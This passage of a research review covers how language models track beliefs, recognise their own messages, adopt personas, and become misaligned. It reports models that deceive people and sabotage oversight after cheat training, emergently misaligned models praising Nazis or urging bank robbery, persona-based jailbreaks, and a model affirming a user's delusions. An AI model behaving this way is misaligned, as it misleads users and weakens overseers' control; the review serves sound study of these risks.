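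Many attention heads in Mistral encoded the facts. Most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. So Mistral represented Noor's false belief, though in far fewer heads than it represented the facts.

Mistral mostly answered with what was true, even when Noor believed otherwise. Choosing between two options, it identified her belief correctly 95% of the time when she had seen the swap but only 33% of the time when she hadn't, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Children who say that Sally will look in the box make the same mistake.

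A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding numbers to a network's activations to push them in a chosen direction while it writes. Pushing in random directions or towards "Noor believes this" had almost no effect. Pushing away from "this is true" raised Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 49%. Pushing towards "Noor believes this and it is false" worked best, raising that accuracy to 66%, though accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Mistral then got both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%, so it was better at telling them apart.

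The same method worked less well on DeepSeek. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right only 38% of the time, up from 37%. Most of the gain on false beliefs probably came from making DeepSeek favour the answer that happens to be right when Noor misses the swap.

Zhu and colleagues treat the heads that track the truth as representing the model's own belief. In these stories, that belief is only what the narrator has stated, and the model has no reason to prefer oat milk or mislead Noor.

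Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended the probing to twelve models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes could usually read the truth from the first layers, while the character's belief appeared only in the middle layers. Larger models and models further trained as chatbots represented the belief better. To check that the probes weren't relying on accidental patterns in the data, the researchers shuffled the labels, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

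They also changed the wording without changing what any character knew. They added ten random tokens (words or word fragments) to the statement, put an irrelevant statement from another story beside it, specified that the statement was about the end of the story, or spelled out the character's initial belief. They expected the last two changes to help. Even changes that didn't affect the meaning could make it harder for a probe to read the character's belief, so a probe that works on one phrasing may fail on another.

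Today's models are much better at these tests. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that models trained to reason before they answer handle reworded and altered versions more consistently. They think the improvement comes from finding the right solution more reliably rather than from a new way of reasoning about minds.

### How a belief gets attached to its holder

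A probe can detect Noor's belief without showing how the network links that belief to Noor. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this link step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model must then say what Carla or Bob believes the cup contains. The right answer is "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob, who didn't see her fill it.

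Prakash and colleagues found that the network numbers the characters, the containers and the drinks in order of appearance. At the word "coffee", it stores the numbers for Carla and the cup beside the number for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network brings their numbers to the end of the text, where it answers. Attention heads there match these numbers to the ones stored at "coffee" and bring back the drink's number, which here means "second drink". Another search uses this number to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback. The story comes before the question, so it makes sense for the network to store the information under labels and retrieve it later.

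One experiment tested this account by copying activations between stories. Suppose the first story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". The second story has the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, and the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The experiment ran the model on both stories and copied the activations at the final token of the second into the first. When the activations came from the last layers, the model answered "tea", because the network had already fetched the word. When they came from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", because at those layers the network holds only a pointer to the first drink mentioned, which in the first story is beer.

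If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, a third lookback connects his beliefs to her actions. When the researchers copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't, the model's answer about Bob's belief changed from "unknown" to the drink. They found similar mechanisms in a 405-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. Because each story had only two characters, they couldn't establish exactly what information the third lookback retrieves.

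This looks more like metarepresentation than simulation, since the network stores the drink under a character and a container and looks it up. But the stories are so simple that answering the questions doesn't require simulating Bob or Carla. To predict the accountant's next invoice, a model would have to combine several beliefs with a goal, and Prakash and colleagues did not study how it does that.

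### One store for beliefs and facts

Besides tracking who holds a belief, a model has to keep that belief apart from the truth. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models nearly always completed a sentence about Anna's opinion with "blue" and one about the facts with "red".

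The researchers looked for the smallest set of directions in the activations that controls the colour. Copying only the numbers along these directions from another text makes the model answer with that text's colour. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% of their normal effect on questions about reality. The network therefore appears to store a believed colour and a real one in the same way, without a label that determines which is which.

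The model selects between the believed colour and the real one at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took a small part of the activations from a text about someone's belief about another object, of a different colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model always answered with the colour Anna believed, never the colour of the other object, so the inserted activations carried an instruction to answer from the belief. A corresponding piece from a factual text switched the answer back to reality. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the first piece cut correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%, and removing the second cut correct answers about facts from 100% to 2%.

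In one Qwen model, a probe on the colour word could still tell perfectly whether the colour came from the clause about Anna or the one about reality, but the part of the network that supplies the colour doesn't depend on that information. An investigator who worked like this might keep the accountant's claims and her own findings in one notebook and choose which to read each time someone asked a question. Avoiding confusion between them would depend on choosing correctly. When the question doesn't specify a point of view, the models usually give the real colour, which is the safer default.

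The same team's companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), found that smaller models handle dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations in much the same way. Directions that controlled one of these also controlled the others, with 71% to 89% of the effect. The models seem to separate other people's beliefs from reality in the same way that they separate the colour of a flower in a painting from its real colour, without a special mechanism for beliefs.

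### A mark on the model's own messages

In all these experiments the model is a reader outside the story. But a chatbot talking to a swindler is a participant, and has to distinguish its own statements from those of others. It receives the conversation as one text, with markers showing whether each message came from the Assistant (the model's own role), the user or the system (usually the developer's instructions).

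In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same neutral description in the system, user and Assistant messages of 25 open-weight models and compared the networks' activations. In 13 of the models, the description was represented distinctly when it appeared as the Assistant's message, while the user and system versions were more similar to each other. Li and colleagues call this distinct representation a self-index.

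They also asked each model who had written the message. Thirteen of the 25 models had the self-index, and seven of those recognised their own messages. None of the other twelve did. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance that all seven would be among the thirteen would be 0.4%. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark along eight directions in each layer. Removing it from the model's message cut the rate of "you" to 7% or less in all seven setups. Adding it to a user's message made the model more likely to claim that message as its own, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Edits in random directions had much less effect.

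Another experiment tested whether the mark affects what a model does. In a number-guessing game, one message says that its author will choose the secret number. If the model wrote the message, it should wait for a guess, and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. The model is never asked who wrote the message. In the setups where the model could play the game reliably, editing the mark either changed the model's role as expected or left it unchanged.

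Li and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves, so the mark shows which role a message occupies, not who composed it. It is like the sender's address on an email, which is the investigator's when she sends her training email, even though she writes in the accountant's style for her own purpose. If a model plays a swindler, the swindler's lines appear in the Assistant's messages, so the mark would presumably attach to them too. It therefore can't show whether the model believes those lines or has adopted the swindler's goals.

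Whether Qwen recognises its own messages also depends partly on formatting. Its template normally adds an empty reasoning block to the Assistant's earlier messages. Leaving this block out lowered the probability that Qwen would identify its own message as its own from 79% to 10%. Qwen did better when it could reason before answering, but still recognised only 63% of its messages.

### Two copies, two priorities and a shared memory

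Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, directly tested whether a model can keep track of its own goal while it has access to another model's. Xu let one model read the other's key-value cache instead of sending text between them. For each token a model reads, every attention head stores a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later tokens, and a value, which holds the information they can retrieve from it. Caching these saves the model from processing the same text again. In some systems, cooperating models pass their caches to one another.

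Xu gave two copies of one model, here called Lambda and Theta, each a private card about choosing a delivery service. Lambda's card told it to prioritise fast delivery, and Theta's told it to prioritise reliability. Both cards also said that Robin, a colleague who wasn't taking part, had been told to prioritise low emissions. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. After Theta had read its card and chosen a service, Xu let it read Lambda's cache.

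Each attention head in Theta then combined information from the two memories:

reading = (1 − β) × own memory + β × Lambda's memory

β = (w × Z_Lambda) ÷ (Z_own + w × Z_Lambda)

Z_Lambda and Z_own measure how strongly each memory matches the head's query, and the experimenter chooses the weight w. If both memories match equally well, β is one half at w = 1, which Xu calls equal weight, and two thirds at w = 2.

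Xu ran 600 versions of the task, with different names and priorities, on each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Theta always gave Lambda's figure when asked about the Thursday surcharge, so it was reading the cache. When asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, it gave Lambda's in 49.3% of answers in Qwen and 49.1% in Llama, an error Xu calls misclaiming. Theta never misclaimed without access to Lambda's cache. At double weight, the misclaiming rates rose to 96% in Qwen and 85% in Llama. In one case, Theta had chosen a service for its reliability, but after reading the cache it wrote that it had picked a different one for its speed, and gave Lambda's code word as its own.

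If Theta ignored ownership completely, we would expect an error rate near half. For example, if Theta always preferred speed to reliability, it would answer correctly whenever speed was its own priority and misclaim whenever speed was Lambda's. Xu assigned each priority to Theta as often as to its partner, so the errors would come to half. Two results support this explanation. When the two copies swapped priorities, Theta usually chose the same priority as before. Theta was also just as confused about Robin when the two cards disagreed about Robin's priority.

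Lambda's name was in the cache, but that didn't help. Rewriting Lambda's card in the third person, to describe what "participant Lambda" had been told, hardly changed the result in Qwen. Xu suspected that position mattered more. Each key encodes its token's position in the text, but nothing in the cache records whose text it was. So far, Lambda's cache had used the same position numbers as Theta's own.

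Xu then moved Lambda's cache to the positions just before Theta's card, without changing the words. Systems that share caches use both arrangements. In separate runs, Xu instead sent Theta a text message with Lambda's reflections on its decision, signed with Lambda's name.

| How Theta received Lambda's information | Qwen: claims Lambda's priority as its own | Llama: claims Lambda's priority as its own | Qwen: names Lambda's priority correctly | Llama: names Lambda's priority correctly |
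|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache at the same positions | 49.3% | 49.1% | 17.3% | 41.0% |
| Cache in front | 5.0% | 43.4% | 12.8% | 31.5% |
| Signed text message | 0% | 0% | 95.2% | 86.6% |

Moving the cache almost eliminated misclaiming in Qwen but barely reduced it in Llama. Theta still gave Lambda's surcharge every time, so it was still reading the cache. Attention to Lambda's memory also fell only slightly, from 46.0% to 42.6% in Qwen at double weight.

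The last two columns, which give the results when Xu asked Theta which priority Lambda had been assigned, show why fewer misclaims did not mean better attribution. In both models, Theta named Lambda's priority less often after the cache was moved. It would have named it more often if the move had helped it sort the priorities by owner. Instead it more often gave Robin's priority, which was on both cards and was its usual guess when it couldn't read Lambda's cache. Moving the cache made Lambda's priority less likely to appear in answers about either Theta or Lambda. Even after the move, Theta got both priorities right only about 11% of the time in each model.

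The signed message worked much better, with no misclaims and mostly correct answers about Lambda. The signature wasn't the whole reason, because Llama never misclaimed an unsigned message either, and Qwen did so in only 14.6% of answers. Unlike the cache, the message also came after Theta's card and contained much less information. Xu didn't test these differences separately.

Theta couldn't detect the problem by examining itself. When Xu asked Qwen whether another participant's memory had been inserted into its own, Qwen answered yes 96% of the time at double weight, but it also answered yes 94% of the time when Xu had inserted a copy of its own memory. It could apparently detect that something had been added, but not whether it came from another participant. A developer who relied on such reports would get nearly as many warnings about harmless copies as about another agent's memory.

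### Facts, reported goals and conduct

Neither copy in Xu's experiment was trying to deceive the other, but the result matters for agents with opposing aims. Xu gives the example of an assistant that negotiates for one user and reads the cache of the other side's assistant. It might report the other side's priorities as its own user's. If the accountant had an assistant like Lambda and the investigator's assistant read that assistant's cache, the investigator's assistant might learn the facts about the fraud but misunderstand its own task.

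Xu also found that facts and assigned goals can leak differently. In a further 600 runs, the two cards listed different surcharges. With the caches at the same positions, Qwen gave Lambda's surcharge in 50.4% of answers and misclaimed its priority in 53.8%. After the move, misclaiming fell to 7.5%, but Qwen still gave Lambda's surcharge in 42.2% of answers. A developer who checked only whether the model remembered its assignment would conclude that the move had worked and miss that the model still often took a disputed fact from its partner. In Llama, both errors fell by only about 7 points.

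A model's report of its assigned goal can also differ from its report of its current goal. Xu asked Theta which priority it was using now. After the move, Llama named Lambda's priority in only 5.8% of answers, down from 49.5%, but in 43.4% it still named Lambda's priority as the one it had been assigned. After reading the unsigned message, by contrast, Llama never misreported its assignment, but in 42% of answers it named Lambda's priority as the one it was now using. An agent can legitimately change its priority after hearing from a partner, so answers of this last kind aren't necessarily mistakes.

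Both kinds of evidence consist only of answers. Theta chose its delivery service before it could read Lambda's cache and never had to choose again, so the experiment doesn't show whether Theta would have ordered a faster, less reliable service. A test of its behaviour would give Theta a new list of services and let it place an order once while it could read the cache and again after it had lost access.

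One of Xu's results suggests that the second order might be normal. In Qwen at double weight, closing the connection before the questions cut misclaiming from 97.1% to 1.3%, even though Theta had written its reflection while connected. The confusion arose mainly while Theta was answering, and mostly ended when it lost access to the other memory. Closing the connection also removed most of what Theta had learned about Lambda's priority. Adopted beliefs or goals would need to persist after the connection closed.

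It would also need a stable idea of which goals were its own. Xu could check Theta's answers because the card specified Theta's priority, but a deployed model has no such card for most of its aims. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) found that training can change what a model treats as part of itself. They trained five models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or its objective. None of the statements expressed a preference or described what the model should do. When asked what to carry over to a second copy, models trained to identify with their objective ranked it first 46 percentage points more often than before training. These were choices in written scenarios, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the models would take on another agent's objective.

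## Does playing a deceptive or mistaken character change what a model believes?

A language model that plays the accountant writes his lies in its own messages, using the same network it uses to answer questions honestly. A human actor can play a liar without changing his own beliefs. To find out whether a model can too, researchers have mostly studied characters who are sincerely wrong, such as scientists with outdated theories, and much less often characters who lie.

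### One network, many characters

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published their persona selection model in February 2026. According to the model, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users mostly deal with. On this view, a training example works like evidence, making the network favour the kinds of character who would plausibly have given the answer it contains.

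If this is right, a model told to play Darwin switches to a character it already knew, and the Assistant should be unchanged when the role ends. But the account leaves open whether the network also has aims of its own. One view compares the network to a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. The opposite view compares it to an operating system, which runs characters but has no aims of its own.

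An intermediate view is that training might add a simple mechanism for choosing characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to try one character after another until the user responds, even though no character cares about engagement. Such a mechanism could also deceive users without any character lying. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user is misled either way, but a search for a lying character would miss the second case because Bob really doesn't know who won.

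An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave the model an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve a probability problem, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias appeared across 50 versions of the experiment, while the pretrained network usually gave each side about 50%. Because the coin toss was in the user's message, the Assistant's preferences had affected the model's prediction of what somebody else would write. In people, this would be an egocentric error. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character the network simulates.

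### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues tested for an effect in the other direction, from a character's beliefs to the network's own representation of what is true. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had an AI model write 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in how the network represents them shows the effect of the character's opinion.

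They induced the personas in four ways:

1. A system prompt described the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
2. The conversation opened with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
3. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions answered in character.
4. Character training started from a short statement of the character's voice and worldview. It taught the model to prefer answers that fit the statement over its own usual answers, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

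For comparison they included models with emergent misalignment, which they produced by training on bad medical advice.

Llama 3.3 70B always identified itself as the character when given the system prompt, and did so 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning. Even with all 32 biographical facts, it did so only 50% of the time.

The researchers measured belief with the probe, rescaled so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1. They also ran their two behavioural tests, the challenge and the follow-up question. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

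| Training | Shift of false statements towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The statements in the first two rows are ones the character would have believed. The 0.28 in the last row covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, while the percentages beside it cover a wider range of false statements.

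Persona fine-tuning produced a convincing Darwin but barely changed how the network represented Darwin's mistakes. When challenged on a mistaken claim, the model usually withdrew it, often while still in character. The model defended itself 64.9% of the time when the challenged claim was true and the character would have accepted it, so it wasn't giving in to every objection. That rate was only 0.5% when the claim was false and the character would have rejected it.

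The system prompt and the biographical facts also had little effect on the representation of truth. They lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including plainly true ones, but least for the falsehoods the character believed. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore describe these falsehoods as protected, rather than as beliefs the model has taken on.

Character training went further, also making the models deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The 0.124 in the table measures how far their representation of truth moved at layer 30 of the network. It is the shift for claims the character believed minus the shift for claims it would have rejected. At that layer, a probe trained on plain text can't separate true statements from false ones in a chat. At layer 56, where it can, the figure is 0.201, and persona fine-tuning is close to zero on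 the same measure. Using the original model's probe instead of retraining one for each character reduces the figure to 0.04, and using the original probe's direction with a new scale raises it to 0.39. All four estimates for character training are positive, so the representation probably moved, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

The high rate of defence may not show that the models adopted the character's beliefs, because the character's system prompt was still present when the researchers tested the fine-tuned and character-trained models. A model instructed to be Darwin ought to defend the aether if it plays him well, so the result could reflect better acting. To find out whether character training changes beliefs outside the role, researchers would need to remove the prompt and ask again.

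The emergently misaligned model had no historical character to play, so acting can't explain its results in the same way. Its probe scores changed substantially for statements about historical evil but hardly at all for ordinary factual errors. However, it defended false claims in all thirteen categories the researchers tested, including ordinary factual errors. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as a general tendency to stick to anything it has already asserted, so the 56% doesn't purely measure new beliefs.

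The amount of training doesn't explain why role-play and emergent misalignment differ. The researchers trained another Llama model to play Ada Lovelace, with the same settings and number of examples as the misaligned model. It defended her false beliefs at most 3.3% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its own false claims at least 45.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that role-play directs a network to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its picture of the world.

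### What a truth probe may be measuring

All of this depends on the probe measuring something like belief, not just how coherent or likely a sentence is. Outdated theories are a hard case because they are false but sound plausible, unlike the simple factual errors in the probe's training data.

Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether the truth probe was just detecting what the character would say. They trained a second probe to separate the falsehoods a character believed from those it would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, but its direction in the activations was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, which suggests the network represents the two properties separately. When they removed the second probe's direction from the character-trained Llama models, 61% of the shift remained.

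The researchers also compared the probe with behaviour, one statement at a time. After persona fine-tuning, a model defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Some of this difference could be due to plausible claims both scoring higher and being easier to defend. But the relationship persisted when the researchers used the change in each score during training instead of the score itself. It was weak in both cases.

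Earlier studies gave some reason to trust probes outside their training data. According to *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), those studies found that probes trained on factual statements also work on answers based on a supplied passage, but they didn't examine how the truth direction changes when a model reads something first.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation can reverse a probe's scores. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and trained a probe on yes-or-no answers to basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was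 supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

They therefore retrained the probe on a mixture of normal and opposite-day examples, so that it had to rely on something that stayed the same in both. They then replayed whole conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The probe's scores for basic science questions stayed roughly stable, but its scores for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed.

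Conversations scripted by a different model had a similar effect to the model's own, but a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker one. This fits the distinction between representing a character and enacting one. A model may be less likely to adopt a character's claims when it reads about the character than when the claims appear in its own earlier messages.

Sturgeon and colleagues found no change this large from a prompt. Perhaps models recognise a role more easily when it is a familiar figure like Darwin than when a conversation gradually becomes strange. This is only a guess, because the two teams also used different models, probes and questions.

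A network may still keep track of the truth when a probe's output reverses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a probe trained only in contexts where a model gives the prescribed answer can't distinguish that answer from the truth. A probe trained on labelled examples from a mixture of contexts, including some where the model didn't comply, recovered the truth perfectly from the final layer of the paper's main model.

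Darwin believed in the aether, so a network that adopted his beliefs would represent it as real, and a truth probe could detect that. But an accountant who invents a supplier knows that it doesn't exist, so even a perfect probe would give the same result whether or not a model playing him had adopted his aims. Sturgeon and colleagues included fictional villains as controls, such as the computer HAL 9000 and the wizard Saruman. These don't test for adopted aims either, because the "beliefs" tested for fictional characters were claims that are true in the character's world.

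### Models that play villains badly

Playing the accountant should be a risk only for a model that can play him. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models can play bad characters at all. They sorted 800 fictional characters into four equal groups: moral paragons like Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains like Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*. They told each model that it was an expert actor, described the character and the scene, and had it continue the story. Another AI model then listed every departure from the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

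S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_m + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the severity ratings, D_m is the highest single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks, which compensates longer scenes for having more room for mistakes.

Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the second and third groups, so the models already had trouble with selfish characters, not only malicious ones. The total drop of 0.59 is roughly what one extra minor lapse takes off a score, so the models could still play villains, though somewhat less well. Letting the models reason before answering didn't help.

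Among villains, the traits with the highest penalties were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. In one scene, the scheming queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, wrote a shouting match in which she insulted him and he threatened her. GLM-4.6 wrote a wary exchange of smiles and hints, which was much closer to the characters. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression, so models replace scheming with anger.

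Yi and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect. GLM-4.6 ranked first of 18 model versions at playing villains but only 10th in a general comparison of chatbots. Claude models near the top of the general ranking placed between 10th and 16th at playing villains. But models from different companies differ in many ways besides safety training. A better test would compare the same model before and after that training, which they did not do. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

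### Playing a villain and predicting one

A model that writes Maeve badly may still know exactly what she would do, just as someone who can't lie convincingly on stage may be good at spotting liars. Or the model may believe that villains behave the way it writes them, which would make it a poor investigator. It would expect the accountant to threaten the clerk when the accountant is actually forging a delivery note.

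Yi and colleagues got similar results from prompts beginning "You are the character" and prompts beginning "You are playing the role". Both ask for a performance, so the comparison doesn't separate playing a character from predicting one. Researchers could separate them by giving each model two tasks on newly written scenes, whose plots it couldn't have memorized. In one, the model would write the character's next lines. In the other, it would read the same scene as an outsider and give a probability to each of several things the character might do next. Heroes would serve as the control. If models scored lower on villains than on heroes only in the writing task, they would understand villains but play them badly. If they scored lower in both tasks, the cause would be their understanding or their willingness to express it.

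The prediction task should also change the villain's situation, for example by having the accountant hear about the new £5,000 limit. A model that adjusts its forecast to match is using his beliefs and goals to predict what he will do, not just a learned pattern such as embezzlers preferring round numbers.

In the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome the Assistant preferred even though it was continuing somebody else's message. A model with the same bias might also mispredict people, underestimating how often they choose to do things the Assistant dislikes, such as deceiving a clerk. In the box game, this would be like giving the strategic deceiver a prior of 2% when it should be 20%. If this bias exists, asking the model to predict the villain instead of playing him would not remove it.

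### Drifting away from the Assistant

A model can also leave its usual character without anyone asking it to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the default Assistant, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. Subtracting the average role activations from the average Assistant activations gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on another identity. Qwen, for example, invented a birthplace and years of work experience.

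The team then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Drift was most likely after messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself, disclosed something painful, or asked it to write in a particular voice. In one case, a user's family was worried about the user's theories of AI consciousness, and Qwen told the user that they weren't losing touch with reality.

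The position of a reply on the axis depended mostly on the message just before it, rather than building up gradually as the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The message reflects the earlier conversation, so the history still matters indirectly.

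To keep models in character, Lu and colleagues tested a method they call activation capping, which changes the activations at a layer like this:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far along the axis the model is, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose τ is 5 and v has length 1. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 × v and raises it to 5. The method applies this correction at several layers for every token.

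The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to become a character likely to help with something harmful. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 5% for the harmful questions alone. The best settings reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

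None of those four tests asked a model to play or predict a villain. In one example, a capped Qwen agreed to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, but then refused the user's requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is the desired response to a jailbreak, but it would be less useful to an investigator who wants to rehearse the accountant's next move. The experiments also used simulated users and fairly small models that didn't reason before answering.

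### After the role ends

Another experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a model keeps a villain's aims after it stops playing the role. They gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The particular role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant. However, the model still had its instructions to be a demon when it received the harmful request, so the result shows that it was still playing the role and doesn't show what it would do afterwards.

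In an uncapped version of the insider-trading conversation, the broker role faded as the user asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's usual range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered unethical questions earlier. The instruction to play the broker was still in the conversation, so Qwen may simply have been following it in the other half.

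These studies measured factual beliefs, role-playing quality and movement away from the model's default character. None checked whether a model still pursued a deceiver's goals after it stopped playing the role.

A researcher could test this by having one copy of a model play the accountant for a long session, a second only predict his invoices, and a third play an honest clerk. The researcher would then tell each copy that the exercise was over and give it real-looking invoices to approve, including some that had been split to stay below the limit. Each copy would do this once with the earlier session in its context and once without it. If a copy approved more of the split invoices only when it could see the session, it would have failed to leave the role behind. That matters in a long conversation but can be fixed by starting a new one. For a model that had only been prompted, clearing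 the context would remove everything the session had added, so a lasting change could come only from further training on what it had written as the accountant.

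## When does exposure to bad behaviour turn into adopting it?

Training a model further on the accountant's forgeries would change its weights, the numbers that carry over from one conversation to the next. Researchers have run many similar experiments with other bad behaviour and found that narrow training can change how a model behaves in areas the training didn't cover. Models can also pick up bad behaviour by reading descriptions of it or by watching other agents get away with it.

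### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code and answers that contained security holes. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the assistant didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

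Most of the model's answers were still normal. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected, and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

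Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it openly and for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The same insecure code had different effects depending on why the assistant seemed to be writing it. The second control resembles the investigator's training email, a forgery made by people who all know it is an exercise.

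In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects other than code, including health, law and car maintenance, and found more misalignment than bad code caused. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Slightly wrong advice caused a little more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

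Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. The resulting models became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a worked example of bad advice. Some began to mention other characters in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it.

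When the team trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, the model deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. For someone worried about a model learning from an embezzler, this narrower change is probably more relevant than broad misalignment.

### What sort of character would do this?

Betley's team suspected that the educational dataset was harmless because it gave the model an innocent explanation for the insecure code. That fits the persona selection model, which treats training examples as evidence about a character.

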